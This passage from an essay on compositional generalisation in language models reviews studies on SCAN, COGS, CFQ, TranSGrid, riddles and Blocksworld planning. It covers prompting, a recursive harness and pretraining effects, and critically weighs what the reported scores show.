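The errors most relevant to composition are those in combining lists. One question asks whether someone held five jobs on the film M2 and also produced, directed and edited both M0 and M1. The query needs eleven statements, five for the jobs on M2 and three for each of the other two films. The model wrote nine, leaving out two of the jobs on M2. Solving questions in stages eliminated this kind of error from the sample.

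The errors in types were different because they broke CFQ's conventions about when a query must state that the answer is a person. The model left the statement out or added it where it did not belong. Following these conventions is more a matter of knowing the database's house style than of combining familiar parts. Most of these errors remained until the prompt included the 12 simple worked examples.

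Solving in stages therefore accounts for 16 of the 44 points gained, and explicit hints about structure for another 12. This division is rough, because the sample is small and the gain from each part might depend on the order in which the parts were added.

On a separate sample of 500 test questions, Drozdov and colleagues compared the full method with simpler prompts that contained 15 exemplars, chosen for the words they shared with the question. When the model gave one answer per question, direct prompting scored 69.8%, chain-of-thought prompting 75.4% and the full method 94.4%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised direct prompting to 80.8% and chain-of-thought prompting to 87.2%. So the model could translate most of these questions without a program to split them, whereas on SCAN both simpler methods scored only about 16%.

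The claim at stake here, one of the four inside "real generalisation", is that the model finds the right combination of steps. On CFQ the model made every grammatical judgement about every new question, but people had decided that it should find the noun phrases first, then the subclauses, then the verbs. A program stored the resulting tree and turned it into a series of questions. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that the neural networks of their day lacked structured representations with parts. The tree is such a representation, but it is a Python object outside the network.

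### A harness in which the model writes the plan

In more recent harnesses, the model does the splitting. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied one called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the full text of a long task in a Python variable rather than in the model's prompt. The model reads the question, writes code to inspect parts of the text, sees what the code prints and writes more code. The code can also call a language model on any slice of the text, and each call returns its answer to the program.

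Suppose the task is to count how many of several thousand short questions ask about a place. The main model can write a loop that sends the questions to sub-calls in batches, collects a label for each question and counts the ones labelled as asking about a place. Nothing in the harness is specific to this task. If the list is eight times as long, the loop makes eight times as many sub-calls, but the main model's code stays much the same and each sub-call still gets a batch of the same size.

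Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in-distribution because the whole is unfamiliar but each call receives a familiar kind of input. They use the term loosely, explaining in a footnote that it covers "prompts that language models can reasonably respond to", whether or not the model trained on anything like them. That comes close to calling an input familiar because the model succeeds on it, which would make the explanation circular. They therefore looked for separate evidence. The main model's transcripts on long tasks closely resembled those of successful runs in training. They report checking the sub-calls against known labels on only one task, where the sub-calls were about equally accurate on short and long versions.

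In the main experiment they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and trained the model in several arrangements. The bare model received the entire text in its prompt. The code-only arrangement let it write Python but not make sub-calls, and the recursive harness let it do both.

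The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on the long versions of the tasks, after training on a mixture of all six short tasks. The second-to-last column instead shows the recursive harness's scores before training.

| Task | Times longer | Bare model | Code only | Recursive, untrained | Recursive, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (retrieving items from a very long text) | 64 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
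| GraphWalks (following links in a graph) | 2–8 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| LongBench-Pro (mixed questions on documents) | 8 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| OOLONG (labelling many items and summarising) | 8 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (labelling items and pairing them) | 4 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval (picking the best of many answers) | 16 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

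Training on short tasks raised the bare model's scores on long ones by at most 0.08, and in some cases not at all. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one task at a time, the bare model often scored higher on the short versions than any harness did, but little of that improvement carried over to the long versions. The recursive harness improved more slowly in training, but its scores on the long versions rose along with its scores on the short ones.

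The comparison on MRCRv2 is lopsided because its test texts are 2 to 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while the model can normally process about 262,000. Even after an adjustment that stretches this limit, the bare model scored zero on every text of more than 2 million tokens. The scores in this row therefore reflect how much text a model can process at once, as well as how well it generalises. The test sets are also small, with 20 to 115 questions each, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

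The code-only column shows where a program alone is not enough. In GraphWalks, a short program can follow the links equally well on a graph of any size. Code can also handle much of MRCRv2. But OOLONG requires reading each item and classifying it, which the model can't easily express as a Python rule. The code-only score on OOLONG fell from 0.14 before training to zero afterwards, while the recursive harness's score rose from 0.32 to 0.60.

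Sub-calls don't guarantee success, however. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model in Pi, a harness for coding agents, in which the model can hand work to helpers but can't call them from inside a program. After the same mixed training, it scored no more than 0.33 on any of the six tests. On short texts, the model in Pi had learned habits that failed on longer ones, such as having helpers read fixed portions of the data.

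The recursive harness comes with written advice that might itself contain the plan. It tells the model to behave as "an orchestrator, not a solver" and to state how the task breaks down before starting. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training without this advice, the results followed roughly the same course on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, MRCRv2, the model settled on a solution that did not generalise to longer texts.

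### Two ways to assign the credit

Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as part of the system that generalises. On this view, one should assess the whole system, as one would assess a person who does long division with pencil and paper. The paper holds the intermediate results, but we still say that the person can divide. The comparison suits the recursive harness better than the CFQ system, because a Python session is about as neutral as a sheet of paper, while the five parsing prompts contain a good deal of grammar that people supplied.

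A sceptic can accept every score and still object that the program around the model does the hard part. A Python loop is systematic by construction, since it treats the ten-thousandth item exactly like the first. If the system handles longer tasks because the loop runs for longer, the model has only had to write the loop and answer short questions. The real finding about neural networks would then be that the model does poorly on long texts by itself.

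The sceptic is largely right about the network on its own. With the same short training tasks, the same model could handle much longer versions when run inside the surrounding program, but hardly at all without it. The objection is weaker against the claim that the model works out how to combine the steps. The evidence on that claim comes from experiments that change the model while keeping the surrounding program, or change who supplies the plan while keeping the model.

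The recursive harness does not seem to do the hard part itself, since it helped one model and hindered another. Zhang and colleagues tested it with two untrained models on eight difficult long-text benchmarks. The newer Qwen3.8-27B averaged 46.1 points with the harness and 30.5 without it, while Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 15.3 with it and 22.6 without it. The harness was the same for both, so the difference must lie in how well each model could use it. The older code-davinci-001 had similar trouble with the prompts for splitting SCAN commands.

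The model learned plans that it could reuse on new material, but it was much less able to come up with a plan for a new kind of task, so the results don't show that it has a general skill of taking problems apart. Training transferred when the subject changed but the plan stayed the same, for example from labelling questions by topic to labelling messages as spam. The same eight benchmarks do not share the structure of the six short training tasks, and after training on those tasks, Qwen3.8-27B gained just 2.4 points on the benchmarks. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 7, which only brought it back to about the level of the bare model, and it did so partly by making fewer sub-calls and relying more on code.

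Supplying the plan made a larger difference. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a separate set of examples from each of the eight benchmarks and had it propose a program for solving them, then build artificial tasks that the same program would solve. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 transcripts in which the model had followed these programs as hints, and its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5. Zhou and colleagues' hand-written decompositions had helped in the same way on school mathematics, and in both cases the model could carry out many more plans than it could find on its own.

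Another experiment tested whether a model can combine whole tasks it can already solve. Zhang and colleagues took 87 tasks on which the trained model, RLM-27B, was right 97.5% of the time. They linked these tasks in random chains of four, and the model had to solve each task to receive the next. If chaining added no difficulty, the model should complete about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴). It completed 55.2% when it worked through each chain in a single session.

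The harness also allows the model to hand the rest of the chain to a fresh copy of itself, which starts with an empty transcript. Telling the model to do this lowered its score to 47.2%, but after training on artificial chains that showed how to hand over, it completed 77.5%. The same training did not help the original Qwen3.8-27B, which was unreliable on the individual tasks. Its completion rate fell from 19.3% in a single session to 9.9% after it learned to hand over. Starting each task with an empty transcript recovered well over half of the performance lost to chaining, but only in a model that could already solve the tasks and had been trained to hand over.

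## What SCAN and similar tests can show

Lake and Baroni trained their networks only on SCAN, so if the training set contained "jump" only by itself, "jump twice" was new to them. A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, which includes many descriptions of people jumping twice and jumping around. Leaving "jump twice" out of the exemplars therefore doesn't make it new to the model. We can claim that a model solves problems beyond those in its training data only if we know what that data contained, and SCAN gives that assurance only for networks trained from scratch.

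### Hedgehogs and invented words

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured how much this matters on COGS, where a system translates English sentences into a formal notation. COGS depends on controlling where certain words appear. For example, "hedgehog" appears in the training set only in subjects, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", and the test set includes sentences like "The cat saw the hedgehog". But T5, a language model often tested on COGS, had been pretrained on a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly included "hedgehog" in both positions.

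Kim and colleagues compare this to a flawed version of an experiment with children. In the original, a child hears that there is one wug, then two, and has to supply the plural. A child who answers "wugs" must have a rule, because the word is invented. If the word were "slug", the child could just remember having heard "slugs".

They therefore replaced the 21 controlled words in COGS with strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In a second experiment, they gave each controlled word a new entry in T5's vocabulary. T5 represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, which are adjusted during pretraining. It can build "bahufowu" from familiar pieces, but the numbers for a new entry have not been through pretraining. In both experiments, they then fine-tuned T5 (trained it further) on the task.

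Another test used the controlled words in familiar positions, to separate the difficulty of a strange word from that of using it in a new place. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Controlled words | All of COGS | Word in a familiar position | Word in a new position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83.3 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented strings (four versions) | 64.2–69.2 | 69.9–78.3 | 74.0–79.8 |
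| New entries, random starting numbers | 32.3 | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New entries, two other starting points | 5.9–6.0 | 37.9–40.4 | 6.8–7.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated compositional generalisation, by 14 to 19 points judging by the results with invented strings. In all four versions, however, their extra test found that T5 did at least as well with an invented string in a new position as in a familiar one. T5 had trouble with invented strings in both positions, so the 14-to-19-point drop is poor evidence that it has trouble recombining them.

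The results with new vocabulary entries are stronger evidence against systematic generalisation. With random starting numbers, T5 usually handled a new word in its familiar position but usually failed when the word appeared in a different position, much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book speaker. It could produce the new words, since about 97% of its answers contained at least one.

Pretraining seems to have made this worse. A smaller T5 scored 28% with new entries, while the same architecture without pretraining scored 75%. But the harm did not grow steadily with the amount of pretraining text. A version pretrained on 100 million tokens scored 79%, and only the full model, which was also pretrained on text from a different source, showed a large gap between familiar and new positions.

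Few users will ever give a model a word represented by random numbers, and Kim and colleagues say it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a person. Even so, T5's accuracy depended heavily on how symbols were represented, which would not be true of a system that applied rules to them.

The original question was whether knowing "X saw Y" is enough to understand "Y saw X", which can't be tested on a model already trained on both. One might object that COGS's formal notation was new to T5, so translating "The cat saw the hedgehog" into it was a new task whatever the pretraining text contained. Kim and colleagues reply that this changes the question to whether a model can adapt to a new task.

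The objection has some support, because familiarity with the test words isn't the only benefit of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or even only on programming languages, improved results on SCAN and COGS compared with training from scratch. A model can learn little from such text about where "hedgehog" can go in an English sentence. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, so the benefit seems to require something like a language.

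*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) extended the invented-word test to SCAN's "turn left" split and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about geography. Pretrained models' scores fell sharply, but those of networks trained from scratch did not. Even with real words, pretraining on English did not guarantee success. On SCAN's "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% while BART, another pretrained model, scored 0.4%, although their scores on COGS were only four points apart.

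That mismatch is typical. Sun and colleagues ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement between different splits averaged 0.22, and even among tests of length generalisation it was only 0.16. Repeating the same test with different random starting points gave 0.76, so chance explains only part of the disagreement. A model's success on SCAN is therefore a weak guide to how it will do on COGS, let alone on tasks outside this family.

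All these models were fine-tuned, but Kim and colleagues say the problem may also affect Drozdov and colleagues' prompting results. The problem is less relevant to the 99.7% that Zhou and colleagues reported for SCAN's length split, where the difficulty comes from the number of actions rather than new uses of words. SCAN had been public for years by then, so its answers may have been in code-davinci-002's training text. But if the model had memorised them, direct prompting would probably have scored higher than 16.7%.

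The model already knew from English what "twice" and "after" mean, so the exemplars may have mainly connected these meanings to SCAN's actions. Replacing "twice", "after" and "around" with invented words in the same prompts would show how much the model can learn from the exemplars alone.

### Following a plan and finding one

Researchers can be sure that a problem is new to a network if they train the network themselves. Qi and colleagues did this with TranSGrid, the puzzle in which a model must turn one six-by-six board of digits into another. They trained seven transformers, with between 1 and 88 million weights, from scratch on 30 million puzzles. They did not prompt the transformers or have them write out their reasoning, so the scores are not direct evidence about large language models. The results are useful here because the researchers gave the same network several versions of one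 task, which shows what each version requires.

There are ten types of move. A row can shift left or right and a column up or down, and the digit pushed off one end reappears at the other. A row can also swap places with the row above or below it, and a column with the column to its left or right. A two-by-two block can rotate in either direction. On a board of this size, that gives 86 moves. Any sequence of moves that produces the target board counts as correct.

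The moves affect one another because they overlap. Shifting a row left and a column up, then shifting the row back and the column back, leaves all but three digits where they started. Someone comparing the two boards sees a small change and has to work out that four large moves caused it. Qi and colleagues built many of their test puzzles from short combinations like this, whose effects mostly cancel.

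They argue that earlier tests of systematic generalisation usually make one or more of three simplifications:

- The parts hardly interact. In SCAN, "jump" contributes the same action whatever surrounds it.
- The test relies on length, so a model may only have to repeat familiar operations more often.
- The input states which actions to perform, as "jump twice and turn left" does.

The gap between ordinary puzzles and TranSGrid remains at lengths covered in training, so Qi and colleagues put each of the other two simplifications back into the puzzle. In one version, the moves act on separate parts of the board whenever the solution is within the training length. In the other, the model receives every move except the last. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the largest model solved with a single answer, and the percentage it solved with at least one of eight answers.

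| Puzzles | One answer | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out test | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| TranSGrid, all | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| TranSGrid, 1–4 moves | 95.9 | 98.4 |
| TranSGrid, 5–8 moves | 54.3 | 65.2 |
| TranSGrid, 9–12 moves | 15.8 | 21.3 |
| With moves kept apart | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| With all but the last move given | 65.3 | 78.4 |

The 15.8% score on the hardest part reflects two difficulties, one of which is length, since the training puzzles had at most nine moves. The version with separate moves is clearer evidence because it keeps the lengths the same. On that version, the model's score returns almost to the ordinary level.

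Qi and colleagues say that the other version also restores performance to roughly that level, but it does so only when the model gets eight attempts. With one attempt, the model regains 10 of the 24 points it had lost. Supplying the earlier moves also shortens the answer to a single move, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing the need to find a plan. The model still has to follow the supplied moves to work out the state of the board before the last one.

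A SCAN command such as "jump around left thrice" specifies every move, and the difficulty is in working out what the words mean together. A perfect score shows that a system can interpret a combination that someone else has specified, but not that it would find a useful combination when given only a goal. Zhou and colleagues had already found, in school mathematics, that a model can have one of these abilities without the other.

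SCAN is still a reasonable test of systematicity, because systematicity doesn't require skill at problem solving. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example was understanding "the girl loves John", which requires no search for a plan. Similarly, someone who knows all the rules of chess and can apply them in every position has a systematic grasp of them, even if they can't find a mate in five. TranSGrid measures systematic knowledge and problem solving together, so it is closer to what people hope for when they ask a language model to reason, but less useful for deciding whether the model has a rule.

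### Scores in 2026

The older tests are still not easy for larger models trained directly on them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ. They first fine-tuned the models to imitate correct answers, then in some runs added reinforcement learning with a reward for each exactly correct answer. The table shows the percentages of correct answers on the test splits.

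| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

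A second reward, which gave partial credit for correct parts and structure, produced similar results. The best score with this reward on SCAN's length split was 23.4%.

These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models can do. Still, results on the length split have changed remarkably little. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network reached 20.8% in 2017, and a pretrained model trained on vastly more text does about as well when it has to produce the whole action sequence. Least-to-most prompting had reached 99.7% four years earlier.

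The "turn left" scores are lower than the 90.3% that Lake and Baroni reported, but scores on this split vary widely between runs. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, T5's score had a standard deviation of 12 points.

A high COGS score can also hide a failure on new sentence structures. Of the 21 types of test sentence in COGS, 18 put known words into new roles and three require new structures, such as deeper nesting than in training. A model that solved all 18 of the first type and none of the other three would score about 86%. T5 came close to this pattern in Kim and colleagues' unmodified test, and Fu and Liu's scores of 81% to 84% are what one would expect from models with the same weakness.

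Transformers can solve the word-based tests without pretraining if they are trained differently. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. The network could not store a fixed meaning for "jump" and had to work it out from the examples given each time. Its error rates on the word-based tests in SCAN and COGS were below 1%. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, trained a small transformer in the usual way but added templates extracted from the data, such as "_ around _ twice". It reached 47.8% on the "jump" split and about 20% on a split that tests "around right".

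### How people do

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people directly, whereas the human side of this comparison had for decades rested largely on thought experiments. They gave the participants 14 examples of an invented language, in which strings of made-up words stood for rows of coloured circles. Some words named a colour, and others modified the words next to them, as "twice" does. The participants then had to produce the circles for ten new instructions.

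The participants' answers matched the rules in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% of cases when the instructions required longer rows than any in the examples. Random guessing would get a row of two circles right 2.8% of the time, and longer rows far less often. The 72.5% can't be compared with the 12% to 23% on SCAN's length split because the two tasks are too different, with SCAN's answers running to 48 actions.

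Models are weak on new structures in COGS, but people don't seem to have the same trouble with them. Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, taught adults a language in which modifiers appeared in only one position in the sentence. The learners tended to use them in other positions too, even when this went against the patterns of English.

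People also made mistakes, and these followed a pattern. In about a quarter of the errors in Lake and Baroni's experiment, people turned each word into exactly one circle, as if every word named a colour. In other errors, they kept the circles in the order of the words when a rule required a different order. Another 29 people, who guessed the meanings of such instructions without any examples, showed the same preferences. People evidently brought expectations about how languages work to the task.

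Whether such errors count against human systematicity depends on what the theory is meant to describe. Russin and colleagues explain that linguists in Chomsky's tradition set aside limits of memory and attention. A speaker who understands "and" could in principle keep adding clauses to a sentence forever, and getting lost after the thirtieth doesn't show that the speaker lacks the rule. If we make this allowance for people, we may make it for models too, and the 13 SCAN commands that code-davinci-002 got wrong could then count as lapses in applying rules it otherwise followed.

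But tiredness and limited memory don't fully explain people's mistakes. Lake and Baroni compared several statistical models of the participants' answers. One assumed that people had learned the correct rules and slipped at random, and another that their slips followed the preferences just described. The second predicted the answers far better. Some participants were, in effect, applying a simpler rule that the examples contradicted. It would therefore be unfair to demand a perfect score from a language model before granting that it generalises systematically.

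Similar scores don't settle whether networks generalise as people do. Lake and Baroni's network gave rule-consistent answers 82.4% of the time and made errors like those of the participants, but they had trained it to do so by mixing human-like mistakes into its training answers at about the human rate. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (2024) reports a less contrived similarity between people, small recurrent networks and large language models, which all learned artificial languages better, and generalised more consistently, when the languages were more regular.

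Comparing what causes the errors is more useful. A change that doesn't affect the rule should have little effect on someone applying it. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested this with 30 well-known riddles and altered versions that had lost their trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no special explanation.

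| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models (average) | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| 100 people | 50.5 | 80.5 |

All nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they gave a clever reading when a plain one was enough. People tended to make the opposite mistake, often taking a real riddle literally. People scored lower than the models on the real riddles partly because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle but could not do the same for the models.

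Researchers tested what the models remembered by giving them the first 40% of each riddle and asking for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve an altered version that looked nearly the same.

Riddles don't test the recombination of primitives, so this result doesn't carry over directly to SCAN. It also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and answered 91% of all the questions correctly. The models had to answer without extended reasoning and give a one-sentence explanation afterwards, so they had no opportunity to count the days before answering.

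## Whether models learn the procedure they are shown

An exemplar that joins last letters step by step demonstrates a procedure that works for a list of any length. A model that learned this procedure from three-word exemplars should do nearly as well on a list of twenty words. It should also succeed when the exemplars demonstrate a more general procedure that covers the same problems. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested both predictions in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, mainly on a puzzle about stacking blocks. They concluded that the models had not learned general procedures from chain-of-thought exemplars, and that pattern matching better explained the gains.

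### Blocksworld and the prompts

The puzzle, Blocksworld, is a standard test in automated planning. Lettered blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and the goal is an arrangement such as "C on A and A on B". The player can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The player can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. A program checks each plan by carrying it out.

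One simple procedure solves every Blocksworld problem by unstacking all the blocks onto the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

Stechly and colleagues paid most attention to an even easier kind of problem, which they call table-to-stack. Every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so one only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order that the goal gives. They used 261 of these problems, with stacks of 3 to 20 blocks, and compared prompts of different generality:

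- The instruction "let's think step by step", with no exemplars, applies to any problem.
- The "progression proof" exemplars list the state of the world before each action, the reason why the action is legal, and the state afterwards. This format suits any planning problem in the same formal language.
- The "universal algorithm" exemplars demonstrate unstacking everything and rebuilding, which covers all of Blocksworld.
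- The "stacking" exemplars only cover table-to-stack problems.

The table shows the percentage of table-to-stack problems that each model solved. "Plain" exemplars contain a problem and its plan, without reasoning.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Plain exemplars, any Blocksworld problem | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
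| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Plain exemplars, table-to-stack | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that "only the most specific and least applicable prompt" retains anything close to the improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%. GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the universal algorithm, and GPT-4 Turbo came within four points of its score with the stacking prompt. Claude 3 Opus scored almost 13 points higher with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt. The universal algorithm's examples also start with blocks in towers, so the models had to recognise that the unstacking was already done in a table-to-stack problem.

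The comparison, however, is not a clean test of generality. The two prompts describe the building stage in nearly the same words, and a model could copy that part without understanding how it fits into the larger procedure. In the versions Stechly and colleagues print, the universal prompt also includes a stack of four blocks, whereas the tallest stack in the stacking prompt has three.

The low scores with the progression proof are weak evidence too. Its exemplars explain why each action is legal but not why it is a good choice, so a model could learn everything in them and still have no basis for choosing which block to move next.

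The results on taller stacks are much better evidence for Stechly and colleagues' view. Accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew beyond those in the exemplars, whichever prompt the model received. The 59.3% is therefore an average over short stacks, on which GPT-4 did well, and tall ones, on which it mostly failed. A taller stack only requires more repetitions of the same step. Accuracy fell in the same way when the researchers tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for. The gains were substantial only for the narrowest ranges, such as stacks in alphabetical order, where the model just has to put the next letter on top.

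Stechly and colleagues also took five answers to each query and kept the most common plan. This lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score with the stacking prompt from 40.6% to 24.5% and barely changed Claude 3 Opus's. Most queries produced five different plans. They attribute this to the large number of possible plans, but a model that reliably followed the stacking procedure would have produced the same plan each time, because the procedure leaves no choice about what to do next.

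### Longer coin flips, names and sums

Stechly and colleagues then made longer versions of Wei and colleagues' two toy tasks and added an arithmetic task, in which the model simplifies nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + (1))). Every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9. These are GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, in per cent, over problems of all lengths. The last column is for exemplars with incorrect reasoning.

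| Task | Longest problem | No exemplars | "Step by step" | Exemplars with steps | Incorrect exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 28 people | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Last letters | 20 words | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
| Arithmetic | 29 operations | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 | not tested |

On coin flips, GPT-4 Turbo did well on problems ten times as long as its exemplars, which had at most three people. It made no mistakes with up to four people, and in a further test with up to 75, its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31. Stechly and colleagues give this result little weight because the task only requires counting the flips, but counting flips and checking whether the total is odd is a general procedure, and the model carried it out well.

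GPT-4 Turbo probably didn't learn the procedure from the exemplars, though. Instructing it to work step by step, without exemplars, worked almost as well as the exemplars on coin flips and slightly better on the other two tasks. The model could evidently do all three tasks already and only had to be prompted to write out the steps.

The scores with incorrect exemplars suggest the same. They were only two or three points lower than with correct ones, whereas a model that was learning its method from the exemplars should have scored much lower. Stechly and colleagues don't explain how they made the incorrect exemplars, so it's hard to know how misleading the exemplars were. Even the coin-flip prompt they print as the ordinary one has two exemplars, out of three, in which the reasoning correctly concludes "no" but the answer line reads "yes".

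On the last-letter and arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell with length much as it had in Blocksworld. Long last-letter answers generally contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the style of the answer and not the procedure. In Zhou and colleagues' transcripts, an older model named every letter correctly and in order, and made mistakes only when joining them, which suggests a different interpretation.

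### What 118 correct sums rule out

Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated small errors as the reason models fail on long problems in the arithmetic task. They tested all 118 calculations the model could need, which were the 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions of one-digit numbers that give a result from 1 to 9. All five models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and the small Llama 3 8B, answered every one correctly. Stechly and colleagues concluded that errors were not accumulating and that the model had failed to learn the algorithm.

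The control shows that the models could do the sums, but each step in the exemplars also requires finding the innermost pair of brackets and copying out the whole expression with the value of that pair in place. With 29 operations, the model has to copy a long string of digits and brackets many times, and none of the 118 problems tests whether it can. If it dropped a bracket in one copy out of twenty, it would make a mistake on most of the longest expressions, even if it knew the algorithm and did every sum correctly. One could check this by giving a model a half-simplified expression and asking for only the next line.

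Another of their results makes it doubtful that the model lacked only the algorithm. When they told the model that every intermediate answer would be a single digit, its score with exemplars rose from 50.4% to 69.3%. The reminder adds no step to the procedure, though it may help a model detect errors. But without exemplars, it lowered the step-by-step score from 56.1% to 42.8%, so the effect of such hints is hard to predict.

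### Exemplars that demonstrate search

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, argue that chain-of-thought exemplars are the wrong kind of demonstration for planning. They go straight from the problem to the solution, whereas a planner often has to try a move, see that it leads nowhere and go back. Sel and colleagues therefore wrote exemplars that show a search, dead ends included. They found that models still lost track of where the blocks were, so in an improved version the exemplars restate the full position at intervals, with a label for each point in the search. The percentages of Blocksworld problems solved were:

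| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 35 | 43 | 25 | 4 |
| Search | 45 | 66 | 35 | 3 |
| Search with positions restated | 82 | 82 | 77 | 5 |

People solve about 78% of such problems. GPT-4 could clearly do much better than its chain-of-thought score, without an outside program to check its moves. Most of its gain came with the improved version, so much of its difficulty was probably in keeping track of the blocks. The smallest model gained almost nothing.

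For the improved version, Sel and colleagues also stopped writing the searches by hand. They took one successful attempt and four failed ones, jumped between them at random, and finished with the steps that reach the goal. On two other puzzles, they compared such random searches with ones that followed human intuition. Random searches scored 70% and intuitive ones 71% on making 24 from four numbers. On crosswords, the scores were 54% and 52%.

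This supports Stechly and colleagues' case as well as Sel and colleagues'. A random search doesn't show which move to try, so the models can't have learned a good strategy from it. They seem to have taken the format from the exemplars (try something, write down the position, go back if necessary) and worked out for themselves which moves to try. Sel and colleagues' main comparison also gives a single score for each method, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would fall on taller stacks.

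Keeping track of a long problem can be difficult even when there is nothing to plan. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes chain-of-thought failures in Blocksworld partly to the need for a consistent picture of the world across many steps. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested this difficulty almost in isolation, using a puzzle where a player pushes a box along a straight corridor to a goal by repeating the same move. The accuracy of GPT-5 and two other reasoning models declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suspect miscounting, though their limit of 32,768 output tokens may also have lowered some scores. It would be strange to say that GPT-5 doesn't know the procedure "keep pushing right", so a fall in accuracy with length is not enough to show that a model lacks a procedure. This weakens Stechly and colleagues' best evidence.

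### Blocksworld since 2024

Stechly and colleagues tested models that are now old, and Blocksworld results have changed a great deal since, beginning with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview without exemplars on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 97.8%, while the best ordinary language model solved 62.6%. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions.

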